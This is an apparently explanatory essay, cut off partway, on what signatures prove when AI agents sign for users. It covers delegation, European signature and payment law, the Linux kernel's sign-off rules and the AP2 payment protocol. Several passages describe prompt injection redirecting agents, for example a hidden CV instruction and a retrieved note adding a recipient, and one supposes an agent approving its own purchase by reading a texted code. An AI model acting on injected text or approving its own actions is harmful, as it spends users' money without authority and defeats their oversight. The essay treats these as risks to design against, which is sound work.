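# When AI agents hold signing keys on behalf of their users

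## What a digital signature proves, and what changes when software does the signing

A digital signature is a string of bits that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number. Anyone who has the matching public number can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. People use signatures in email, bank transfers and software distribution to check who sent something and that nobody has altered it since.

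For most of the history of digital signatures, a person or a fairly simple program with one fixed job triggered the signing. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and take actions for a user, now send email, accept contract terms, commit code and pay for goods, and many of these acts carry a signature. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is the company that runs the agent. The verifier is whoever receives the signed object and must decide whether to rely on it, such as a merchant, a bank or a code host. The signature might be meant to show the verifier that a person approved the act, that the agent kept within limits a person had set, that a known company runs the agent, or only that the user will answer for the result. A signature proves little on its own, and it helps to understand why before choosing among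 these meanings.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

The US standards agency lays down the procedure in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Each signer has a key pair: a private key *sk*, or signing key, which must stay secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may know. To sign a message *m*, the signer's computer usually begins with a hash function *H*, which condenses a message of any length into a digest of fixed length, *H(m)*. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a message that yields a given digest, or to find two messages that share one. The computer then calculates the signature *s*:

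s = Sign(sk, H(m))

It sends *m* and *s* together. The verifier's computer hashes the message it received, using the same function, and calculates

Verify(pk, m, s)

which comes out as 1 if the signature fits that message and that public key, and 0 otherwise. (EdDSA, one of the algorithms that NIST approves, takes in the message itself rather than its digest. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

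Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme as a game. *Secure Proxy Signature Schemes for Delegation of Signing Rights* (Boldyreva, Palacio and Warinschi, 2010) gives the usual version. The attacker knows *pk* and can have the signer sign any messages the attacker chooses. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

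An attacker who persuades the signer to sign a harmful message does not win the game, because the signer really did sign it. The mathematics protects against forgery, but not against bad choices by a signer who holds the right key.

A valid signature proves that someone, or something, able to use the key signed these exact bytes. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes signatures as evidence of origin, meaning that the sender knew a certain key, and treats whether an agent's action is authorised, compliant or correct as a separate question. A signature also does not prove that the content is true. If companies sign logs of what their agents did, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, each signature commits a company to the accuracy of its log but does not prove that the logged action happened.

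The NIST standard does not require a human signer. It defines a signatory as an entity that generates a signature with a private key, and an entity as a person, an organisation, a device or a process. An agent that signs is therefore a signatory under that definition.

### Certificates, tokens, delegation and prompt injection

A public key is a number, and the signature formulas do not connect it to anybody. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A certificate is a statement that ties a public key to a named owner, signed by a certification authority, an organisation the verifier already trusts. NIST accordingly distinguishes verifying a signature, which means running the formula, from validating it, which also requires assurance of the signer's identity, the soundness of the public key, and the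 signer's possession of the private key at the time of signing.

For many tasks, agents use an access token rather than the user's signature. A token is a string that a service issues to let a program act in a user's account without the password. A calendar application, for example, can use one to read someone's appointments. The most common standard for such permissions is OAuth 2.0. Its designers meant access to continue while the user is offline, which suits agents well but also means that an agent may act while the user is asleep.

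In delegation, a principal grants some of their authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on to another agent. South, Marro and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that outsiders should be able to verify three things about a delegated request: that it comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the human has granted the permissions it needs. Certificates, tokens and grants normally expire, so a forgotten one stops working by itself. Revoking one, which means withdrawing it before it expires, is harder because every verifier has to be informed.

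Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads that makes the agent act against its user's wishes. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. The software may obey the instruction instead of reading it as part of the document. Developers have tried to train models to tell instructions from data, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency likens a language model to a "confusable deputy", a program that someone without its authority can trick into using that authority for them.

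Prompt injection matters so much for signatures because an attacker who misleads an agent into signing gets a valid signature without stealing a key or forging anything. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe injection as a way around authorisation. The attacker starts the action, but the authority behind it belongs to the user.

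### Four things that a handwritten signature holds together

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, lists three basic functions of a signature on paper. It identifies a person, associates that person with the content of a document, and attests to an intention, such as the intention to be bound by a contract. When a purchasing manager signs an order, her signature does all three at once. She controls the pen, her employer has authorized her to place such orders, and she intends to place this one. If the order goes wrong, the supplier knows whom to hold accountable.

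If an agent handles the same order, control, authority, intent and accountability can end up in four different places. The signing key may sit on the operator's server. The authority comes from the manager, perhaps through one sentence typed into a chat window. Her intent covers the general aim, but a language model picks the product, quantity and price. Accountability might rest with her, her employer or the operator, depending on contracts and on laws written without agents in mind.

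The question of who is signing is older than AI. *Who Is Signing?* (Hardman, 2026) compares it to asking who is flying a plane. Alice is the captain, but for thirty seconds she hands the controls to a trainee. One airline owns the plane, a sister company sells the tickets, and both belong to Lufthansa. A lawyer, a regulator, a passenger and an insurer could each give a different and reasonable answer about who is flying. Large organisations have always signed things through employees, contractors and automated systems. Agents bring the same ambiguity to individuals, and they add a decision-maker that a stranger can redirect through text the agent reads.

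Intent is the hardest of the four to prove. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation, the property that stops a party from credibly denying an act. Key-holder non-repudiation shows that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and existing cryptography provides it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would show that a human understood and meant the signature's particular effect. Nobody knows how to provide that in general, because the model's path from a request to an action leaves no cryptographic trace. They conclude that more cryptography cannot solve this problem, and that either a human has to confirm consequential actions or someone has to prove formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

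Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". The agent passes the job to a second agent, which charges $847 to the user's card under a ceiling of $1,500. The ceiling is easy to check, but a $1,400 ticket would pass the same check while plainly breaking the instruction. None of the mechanisms they reviewed has a standard way to represent the step from "cheapest flight" to a specific charge.

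Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish a grant, which gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or a wider grant. They also insist that information may properly influence an agent's decision without conferring any authority. For example, an agent can look up the approved recipient's address in a company directory, but a retrieved document that says "also send this to the following address" cannot approve another recipient. If the agent follows that instruction anyway, the signature on the outgoing message looks the same as it would if the message had gone only to the approved recipient.

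*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", an entity with its own keys and a human principal behind it. The paper claims that outsiders can confirm a wire transfer was authorised by checking its signature, and that investigators can trace a key back through the chain of delegation to the human. The claim about tracing seems right, because a scheme that records who stands behind each key gives the victim of a bad transfer someone to find. The claim about authorisation is too strong. If an injected instruction prompted the transfer, the signature would still be valid, but it would establish only that the key had permission to make transfers of that sort.

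Even the tracing is uncommon. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. If the sample is representative, about three-quarters of organisations could not reliably name the person behind an agent's action.

### What a signer may be stating

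Even when the right person signs with the right key, the signature can mean different things. Hardman lists six possibilities: the signer created the content, witnessed it, asserts that it is true, endorses it, authorises an action, or is acting on behalf of someone else. People who sign a petition did not write it and may dislike some of its sentences. A notary who stamps a deed certifies that an identified person signed it willingly, but takes no position on its terms.

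A verifier cannot tell from the bytes alone which statement the signer had in mind. Hardman writes in *Signing Doesn't Always Claim Authorship* that a signature "is evidence that a signing mechanism ran". Its meaning has to come from the protocol, a policy, the ceremony around the signing, or other evidence. Some designers write the meaning into the format. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital credentials, for instance, has a field for the purpose of a signature, so that verifiers don't have to guess.

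Outsiders also cannot see how an organisation came to sign. One company may require two managers to approve each payment before its system releases the key. Another may run an unattended script with a leaked secret. If each publishes a single public key, their signatures look identical. Hardman thinks this is the real danger with agents. An agent's signature may reflect a human's intent, delegated authority, an automated rule or an accident, and the verifier cannot tell which. He would replace "who is signing?" with several questions: who controlled the key, in what role it was used, whose intent the signature represents, what authority links the signer to an accountable principal, and which of these an outsider can inspect rather than assume.

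### Speaking for someone else

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before language models. In 1993 Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, gave a logic for deciding whether to grant a request that one party makes for another. "A says s" means that party A makes the statement or request s. Keys count as parties too, so a message that checks out against the key K is one that "K says". The expression A ⇒ B, which they read as "A speaks for B", means that whatever A says, B says as well:

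(A ⇒ B) implies that if A says s, then B says s

A certificate is an authority's statement that a key speaks for a person. For a user U with key K_U and an agent G with key K_G, the logic gives three results, depending on how the agent signs.

| How the agent signs | What the verifier receives | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's key | K_U says s | U says s |
| With its own key, and no proof of delegation | K_G says that U says s | G, quoting U, says s |
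| With its own key, and a certificate of delegation from the user | The same, plus K_U's statement that G is U's delegate | G, for U, says s |

In the top row, the verifier cannot tell that software was involved, so it cannot treat the request with more care. In the other two rows, it can identify both the user and the agent and take both into account. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that refuses a workstation it knows to be malicious, even when an innocent user has logged on to it.

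The logic's inventors acknowledge some of its limits. They note that a delegate may do "some checking that s is reasonable" before passing on a request, but the formulas do not depend on whether it did, and prompt injection corrupts exactly this checking. They also conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention", because it depends on what users hand out and what verifiers agree to accept. Finally, they warn that if a user delegates to a workstation for many hours and then walks away, an attacker who takes over the machine before the grant expires gains the user's powers. They propose an extra key that the workstation deletes when the user leaves, which makes the grant useless even though it is still formally valid.

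In 1996 Mambo, Usuda and Okamoto proposed proxy signatures, which let a designated signer sign on behalf of an original signer, and classified them by how much the original signer delegates. In the crudest form, full delegation, the original signer hands over the secret key. Boldyreva and colleagues point out that this depends entirely on the proxy's honesty, that the original signer cannot restrict the proxy to certain messages or a certain period, and that a second copy of the key makes theft more likely.

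Delegation by warrant avoids these problems. The user signs a warrant *w*, which names the agent's public key and describes a set *W* of messages that the agent may sign. The agent signs each message *m* with its own key and attaches the warrant. The verifier accepts only if three conditions hold:

Verify(pk_U, w, s₁) = 1, Verify(pk_G, m, s₂) = 1, and m is in W

where *s₁* is the user's signature on the warrant and *s₂* the agent's signature on the message. Checking takes about twice as long as for an ordinary signature. Boldyreva and colleagues found that a direct implementation is open to attack, but they repaired it and proved the repaired version secure, provided that the underlying signature scheme is.

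The warrant, *W*, is defined as a program that takes in the message and returns yes or no. It can check a rule such as "at most 1,500 dollars, payable to an airline", because the amount and the payee appear in the payment message, but not "the cheapest flight", because that depends on other fares that are not in the message. A warrant can therefore limit what an agent signs, but it can't test much of what people want from an agent.

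*Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) raised a more practical doubt with the question "Who is using my key?" PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system of certificates and authorities that links keys to names. Ellison and Schneier argued that a certificate tells the verifier whose key it is, but the key usually sits on an ordinary computer, exposed to viruses and to anyone who walks past. Even a tamper-resistant card offers limited protection if an infected computer can get it to sign something its owner never meant to sign. In 2000 the software that misused a key was an intruder. The question is harder to answer after the fact when the software is an agent, because the user has allowed it to use the key, or at least to ask for signatures.

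### Four cases

What a verifier wants from a signature varies with the transaction, and four examples cover most of the range.

The simplest case is a signed email. A sales manager's agent writes to a customer to confirm that an order will arrive on 12 March. The customer would like the signature to mean that the message comes from the manager and that she stands behind the date. Few customers would mind that software chose the words, but they would object strongly if the manager didn't know about the date.

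When a manufacturer's agent signs a packaging company's terms for a year of deliveries, the packaging company wants the signature to show that the manufacturer intends to be bound and that whoever agreed had the power to bind it. The signature doesn't need to show who wrote the terms, since the packaging company wrote them. If the agent had no authority to buy packaging, the packaging company could be left with a warehouse full of boxes and a dispute over whether the manufacturer is bound, even if the signature is technically valid.

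In the third case, an agent fixes a bug in a software project and commits the change (adds it to the project's recorded history) under a developer's name. The project's maintainers would like the signature to show who produced the code and whether a competent person has read it. But a signature made with the developer's key could equally mean that she wrote the code, that she reviewed it, or that a tool ran under her account while she was away.

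The last case is a purchase, such as the Tokyo flight. The airline and the bank that issued the card want the signature to show that the cardholder authorised paying this amount to this merchant and cannot credibly deny it later. Payment companies are already building systems for this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes one example, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which expresses the user's authorisation as signed mandates tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction. The cardholder also wants to know that the agent looked for the cheapest seat, which the airline has little reason to check.

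Engineers, lawmakers and researchers have given five main answers to the question of what an agent's signature should attest:

1. A person should approve every signature, having seen what it covers.
2. The agent should sign with its own key, within limits that the user has signed in advance.
3. The company that runs the agent should vouch for it.
4. The signature is the user's, whatever produced it, and the user answers for the result.
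5. The signature should also cover what the decision rested on, such as the instructions and information that led the agent to act.

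## First view: a person should approve every signature

On the first view, an agent may find the goods, negotiate the terms, write the code and fill in every field, but it may not sign. A person looks at exactly what the signature will cover and decides whether to sign. People who hold this view see a signature as a promise or a certification. They argue that an agent cannot make either because nobody can hold it responsible afterwards.

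On this view, a person must approve the exact document the agent signs. A manager who tells an agent to order more boxes has not approved the contract that comes back an hour later. If the price changes after she reads that contract, she has not approved the new version either.

### Code: the Linux kernel's sign-off

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have the clearest rule of this kind. Each proposed change, called a patch, ends with a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and an email address. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, states that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because "only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin".

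The kernel community adopted that certificate in May 2004, according to the Embedded Linux Wiki's page *Developer Certificate Of Origin*. The text, which the kernel developers reproduce in *Sign your work*, is mainly about where a patch came from. The contributor certifies one of three things:

- She created the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open source licence.
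- It builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, carries a licence allowing her to submit it.
- Another person who certified one of these things gave it to her, and she has not modified it.

She also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and her sign-off indefinitely. She does not certify that the code works, or even that she has read it.

Code from an agent doesn't fit these options well. The third requires that "some other person" has already certified the patch, and a developer can't count her agent as that person. She has to rely on one of the first two, although she may not know which existing programs the model drew on.

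The Linux kernel's rules for AI tools therefore require more than the certificate does. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and that maintainers may reject a submission without detailed review if the contributor cannot do so.

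An agent may do nearly everything short of signing. For bug fixes, the Linux kernel documentation has the assistant try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, commit it with a detailed message and work out which maintainers should receive it. The assistant then has to leave the result for a human to review, and "must never send anything itself".

### How the kernel's rule came about

Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed in 2025 that assistants should identify themselves in a "Co-developed-by" line. In *[RFC 0/2] Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, he included a test in which Anthropic's Claude read his instructions and answered that only the human developer should add the sign-off because it is "a legal certification". The Linux news site LWN reported that another developer, David Alan Gilbert, preferred a "Generated-by" line that would also cover older, non-AI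 tools.

The maintainers discussed the matter at their 2025 summit and, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), settled on human accountability for every patch, disclosure of tools, and no purely machine-generated submissions. Levin sent a draft that December, in *[PATCH] README* (2025). Jonathan Corbet, who looks after the kernel's documentation, asked him to move the text into its own file and said he would apply it if nobody objected. Some weeks later, Corbet reported no objections and applied it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merged the document in February 2026, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

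That version also introduced an "Assisted-by" line. The original *AI Coding Assistants* gave the example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", which names an agent, a model version and two code-analysis tools. The line gives reviewers a reason to look harder at a patch and leaves a record of how much developers use AI, but it doesn't certify anything.

It lasted less than a year. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* complained that naming models gave software companies free advertising, and shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". A day later, Layton (2026) proposed dropping the requirement altogether on the kernel's mailing list, because many contributors ignored it and nobody had said clearly what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected because he wanted the "signal" that someone was using a language model. But Corbet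 (2026), in a later message about *[PATCH] coding-assistants* noted that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches.

By October the maintainers had better numbers. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3 carried the line, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), while developers believed that AI use was much more common. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that key maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, and the current document no longer includes it. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they are asking for this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of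 patches, rather than in the permanent history.

Throughout all of this, the maintainers left the ban on agents adding a sign-off unchanged. They decided they could manage without a permanent record of which software had helped, but they still wanted a named person responsible for each patch. The ban is no easier to enforce than the disclosure rule was, because nobody can tell from a patch whether a human or an agent typed the sign-off. The maintainers depend on contributors' honesty.

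### Why a line of text matters for cryptographic signatures

A sign-off is a line of text and involves no cryptography. According to OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, git, the program most developers use to record changes, adds the line when they run the commit command with the option "-s". An agent with access to a developer's terminal can do the same. Git produces a cryptographic signature only with the capital "-S" option, and only if it can use a signing key.

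The kernel's argument also applies to signing keys because it concerns who is making the statement, not how hard the mark is to forge. If an agent can use a developer's key without asking her, it can produce a valid signature as easily as it can type her name, and either one makes the patch look as though she has vouched for it.

Cryptography does offer one thing that a line of text cannot. A developer can keep her key on a small device that signs only when she presses a button, so that the agent physically can't finish the job without her. The sign-off has an advantage of its own, which is that the certificate spells out what the signer claims, whereas a bare signature leaves that open. A project that wanted both would ask for a sign-off inside a commit that the developer then signs on her device. (Some companies have their agents sign commits with the company's own key, but such a signature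 vouches for the agent's origin and doesn't show that a person approved the change.)

### Contracts: "sole control" in European law

Article 3 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation (2014), which governs electronic signatures, defines a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature", so neither an agent nor a company can be one. Companies use electronic seals instead, which show that a document came from them and that nobody has altered it.

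The regulation has three levels of signature. The basic level covers almost any electronic data that a person uses to sign, including a name typed under an email. An advanced signature must meet the four conditions of Article 26. It must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be capable of identifying them, and be linked to the signed data so that any later change is detectable. The remaining condition, which matters most for agents, is that the signatory can use the signing key, "with a high level of confidence", under their sole control. A qualified signature is an advanced one made with a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. Under Article 25, it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

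Sole control doesn't require the signatory to keep the key at home. The regulation's preamble expressly allows people to entrust it to a provider, as long as the provider's procedures leave them in sole control of its use. Many businesses sign this way. Suppose that the manufacturer's agent from the packaging example has agreed terms and wants the purchasing manager's signature:

1. The agent uploads the final contract *m* to the signing service, which calculates its hash, *H(m)*.
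2. The service shows the contract to the manager on her phone.
3. She reads it and approves, using a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. Her phone sends an activation code that is tied to her identity, her key and *H(m)*.
5. The provider's secure hardware checks the code and signs *H(m)* with her key.

If the agent swaps in another contract after step 3, the hash changes and the hardware will not sign. The European standard for such services, EN 419 241-1, requires the code to be tied to the document in this way at the higher of its two assurance levels. Although the agent triggered the process, the signature is still the manager's.

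If the manager gives the agent her PIN and leaves it to complete steps 3 and 4, the signature contains the same bytes. But she no longer has sole control of the key in any ordinary sense, so the signature arguably fails Article 26. The contract is not necessarily void. Article 25 also prevents courts from rejecting an electronic signature merely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified level, and most commercial contracts don't need an advanced signature. The manufacturer does lose the stronger legal status, and the packaging company may not find out until there is a dispute.

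This rule requires less than the first view, because Article 26 is about control of the key and does not require the signatory to read each document. The same European standard lets one activation cover a set of documents, so a manager can approve fifty contracts with one fingerprint. The rules for certified devices require only that a device not alter the data or prevent the signatory from seeing it before signing. One could argue that a manager who sets up an agent, watches it and can switch it off has kept sole control, as if she had written a script to sign routine forms. That argument seems weak for an agent that reads email from strangers. If any of them might redirect it, the manager can hardly claim a high level of confidence that she alone decides when it uses her key.

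### Payments: what you see is what you sign

Even a careful person can approve the wrong thing, because they rely on software to display the data that the key will sign. If an attacker controls that software, the screen can show a $50 payment to a dentist while the key signs a $5,000 payment to someone else. To prevent this, the display must accurately show the data that the key will sign. Cryptographers call this "what you see is what you sign", a phrase that Landrock and Pedersen examined in a 1998 article of that name.

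A person approving a signature can't rely on the agent's summary of what is being signed. If injected text has misled the agent, its summary may be wrong in just the way the attacker wants. The person needs to see the details on a trusted screen or device that no language model controls and that works directly from the data to be signed.

The purest example is a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen and buttons that stores the key to someone's cryptocurrency. A computer, or an agent running on it, sends the device a proposed transaction. The device decodes it, shows the recipient and the amount, and signs only if the owner presses a button. The key never leaves the device. When the device cannot decode a complicated transaction, it may show little more than a string of digits. Approving such a transaction anyway is called "blind signing", and it defeats the purpose of asking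 the owner to approve.

Ledger, which makes these wallets, has adopted the slogan "Agents Propose, Humans Sign". Its *Attestation (Agentic)* (2026) describes a process in which the human uses the secure screen to review and sign a grant of authority, with terms such as a spending limit and a time frame. The agent then carries out transactions within those terms without asking again. Although the slogan sounds like the first view, this process is closer to the second, because the person approves the limits but not the individual payments.

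For ordinary bank and card payments, European law ties approval to the transaction itself. The second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, Article 97 adds that these must link the transaction dynamically to a specific amount and a specific payee. Under the detailed rules that the European Commission issued in 2018, the bank must make the payer aware of both, and the authentication code must become invalid if either changes. A bank could satisfy this with a code such as

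c = MAC(k, amount, payee, n)

where *k* is a secret that the bank shares with the customer's phone, *n* is a number used only once, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can predict without *k*. The bank recalculates *c* from the payment it is about to make. If a misled agent has changed $847 to $1,400 since the customer approved, the two codes differ and the payment fails. AP2's direct mode, in which the user approves the finished purchase, follows the same principle.

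The code protects only the amount and the payee. A cardholder who sees "$847, payable to the airline" can spot a wrong price, but the code would be the same if the flight were on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. She would need to see the itinerary too, and the payment rule doesn't require the airline or the bank to show it. The approval also has to come from a person. If the bank texts a code to the customer and her agent can read her messages, the agent can approve its own purchase.

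The European rules don't require a fresh approval every time either. Banks may skip it for remote payments of up to €30, until the skipped payments exceed €100 in total or number more than five, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. Regulators judged that the inconvenience of approving these payments outweighed the risk of skipping approval. The same trade-off will arise with agents that make many small purchases.

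### What the view gains, and what it gives up

The best argument for the first view is that nobody has to interpret the user's instructions. A computer can't check the Tokyo instruction as a signed limit, but a person looking at a specific ticket doesn't need one. She can notice the wrong day, an absurd layover or an airline she dislikes, even if she never thought to forbid it.

Responsibility also becomes simpler. If the packaging contract turns out badly, the manager can't say that the agent exceeded its instructions, because she saw the contract and signed it. The packaging company has no chain of delegation to check and can use existing certificates and laws. An attacker who takes over the agent can only make proposals, which the manager would still have to approve. All of this assumes that people read what they approve, and no signature scheme can ensure that they do.

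The drawback is that the agent can't finish anything while its user is away. A fare that appears at three in the morning may be gone by breakfast. A developer who leaves an agent working overnight may wake up to forty patches that she has to understand before signing, so the agent's speed mostly creates a backlog. The kernel developers openly accept this drawback. In their guidelines, they describe reviewers' and maintainers' time as scarce and tell contributors not to submit a patch they cannot defend, however quickly a tool produced it.

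The burden of approving every signature is reasonable for code that runs on billions of devices or for a year-long supply contract. It is harder to justify for a €4 purchase, or for an agent meant to handle hundreds of small transactions that its user would rather not think about.

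## Second view: the agent should sign with its own key, within limits the user has signed

On the second view, the user signs a set of limits once, in advance, and the agent acts alone within them, signing each act with its own key. The verifier receives both signatures. A shop can therefore see that software picked the shoes, that a particular person allowed it to, and what limits she set.

The basic idea, delegation by warrant, dates from the 1990s, and the verifier still makes the same checks. Since 2025, companies have been adding the details a real purchase needs, such as which limits a shop's software can test, who tests them, and what the user sees before she signs.

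Supporters of this view accept that nobody will check individual purchases, because this lets the agent book a fare that appears at three in the morning. If something goes wrong, the damage should stay within limits the user chose.

### Why the service should know the limits

Most people who restrict an agent today do so in its instructions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, object that this is one-sided, because the service the agent uses isn't told about the limit and so can't help enforce it. The agent may also misread the instruction, or an attacker may persuade it to disobey.

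They give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its recommendation on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

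South and colleagues propose three signed tokens. An ID token, like the ones behind "log in with Google" buttons, identifies the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list what it can do. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. It can also set the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address where services can check for revocation. A service that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens before it gives the agent access.

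South and colleagues want the limits in a structured format because ordinary software can enforce "read-only access to this folder" but not "keep away from sensitive data". Few users would write such rules by hand, so a language model would draft them. In one example, a user writes that the agent may use the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a rule that lists the specific folders, and the user corrects or approves it. They admit that users may miss errors in the translation, and that long rules are harder to check.

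Engineers don't have to build all this from nothing. OAuth has three extensions that do part of the job:

- *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) lets a token name both a subject and an actor, such as a manager and her purchasing agent. If the agent hands the job to a second agent, a new token can name the second agent as the actor and keep the first as a record. With impersonation, the alternative, the service sees only the manager's name.
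- *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023) adds structured permissions to the older one-word kind, such as "payments". One of its examples is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account.
- *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (2023) ties a token to a key. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, like cash. A key-bound token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent must sign a short proof for each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it.

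In OAuth, however, a server issues the token, not the user. A service that receives one has to trust that the server issued it only after the user clicked "Allow". A delegation token that the user signs herself is better evidence if she later denies having granted anything.

South and colleagues also see a privacy risk in relying on identity providers such as Google, which could track which services each agent visits. An alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that its holder keeps and can show to anyone without going through a central provider each time. Google's payment protocol, AP2, uses verifiable credentials.

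### AP2's five roles

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, came out in 2026 when Google donated the protocol to an industry body. According to the FIDO Alliance, the body in question, it added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
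- The trusted surface shows the user the terms and takes her consent.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds her payment details and releases them for an approved purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment on the merchant's side.

One company may play several roles. A shop can process its own payments, and the company that makes the agent can build the trusted surface into another part of the same app.

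Only the trusted surface has to be free of language models. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. If a model drew the approval screen, injected text could make it show "at most $150" while the user's key signed a limit of $1,500. The other roles may use models, but the checks on signatures and limits must run in ordinary code.

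The user's approval consists of two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what she is buying, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how much she pays, to whom and from which card, and the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check it. Because the two are separate, the bank doesn't have to learn what is in the basket.

Each mandate can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, approving one specific transaction. When the user is at the screen, she signs the closed mandates herself, and AP2 fits the first view. When she is away, the agent signs them, relying on open mandates that she signed earlier.

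### Buying one pair of shoes

Suppose that Ana wants a certain running shoe in size 9. Two shops she trusts, Harbour Shoes and Northgate Sports, both sell it for $165. At nine on Monday morning she tells her agent to buy one pair if the price drops below $150 in the next 48 hours. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up the shoe's item number at each shop and drafts two open mandates.
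2. The trusted surface on Ana's phone shows the terms: one pair, these two item numbers, these two shops, at most $149.99, the card ending in 4242, until nine on Wednesday. She approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs both mandates with her key.
3. Late on Tuesday, Harbour cuts the price to $139. The agent fills a basket, and Harbour's computer signs a checkout, *J*, with the item, the total and the returns policy.
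4. The agent's software calculates the hash *h = H(J)*, puts *h* into two closed mandates, and signs them with the agent's key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends that token and the two checkout mandates to Harbour. Harbour checks the mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which makes its own checks and takes the payment.
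7. The processor and Harbour each sign a receipt.

By the end there are seven signed objects:

| Object | Main fields | Signer | Who checks or keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Permitted shops and item numbers, quantity 1, agent's public key, expiry | Ana | Harbour |
| Open payment mandate | Maximum of 14,999 US cents, permitted payees and card, hash of the open checkout mandate, agent's public key, expiry | Ana | Credential provider, card network, processor |
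| Checkout *J* | Order number, shop, item, quantity, total of $139, returns policy | Harbour | Harbour, against the current basket |
| Closed checkout mandate | *J*, its hash *h*, hash of the open checkout mandate | Agent | Harbour |
| Closed payment mandate | *h*, payee, 13,900 US cents, card, hash of the open payment mandate | Agent | Credential provider, card network, processor |
| Payment receipt | Result, time, payment number, hash of the closed payment mandate | Processor | Agent, credential provider, sometimes the network |
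| Checkout receipt | Result, time, order number, hash of the closed checkout mandate | Harbour | Agent |

Every open mandate must include the agent's public key in a field called *cnf*, short for "confirmation". Anyone who copies Ana's open mandates can't spend her money without the agent's private key. The designers recommend the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task. Ana needs 48 hours, while the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour.

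Because the hash *h* appears in both closed mandates, an attacker can't attach approval for a $139 payment to another basket. If Harbour changes even the returns policy, *J* has a different hash and the agent has to sign again. Each closed mandate also contains the hash of the open one it relies on, so nobody can later claim that it was signed under a broader permission.

Harbour's software checks that Ana's signature is valid and the mandate has not expired, that the closed mandate carries a signature from the key in the *cnf* field, that *h* is the hash of the checkout it issued, and that the shop, the item and the quantity match Ana's limits. The credential provider makes the same signature checks on the payment mandates and then tests the payee, the card and the amount:

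13,900 ≤ 14,999

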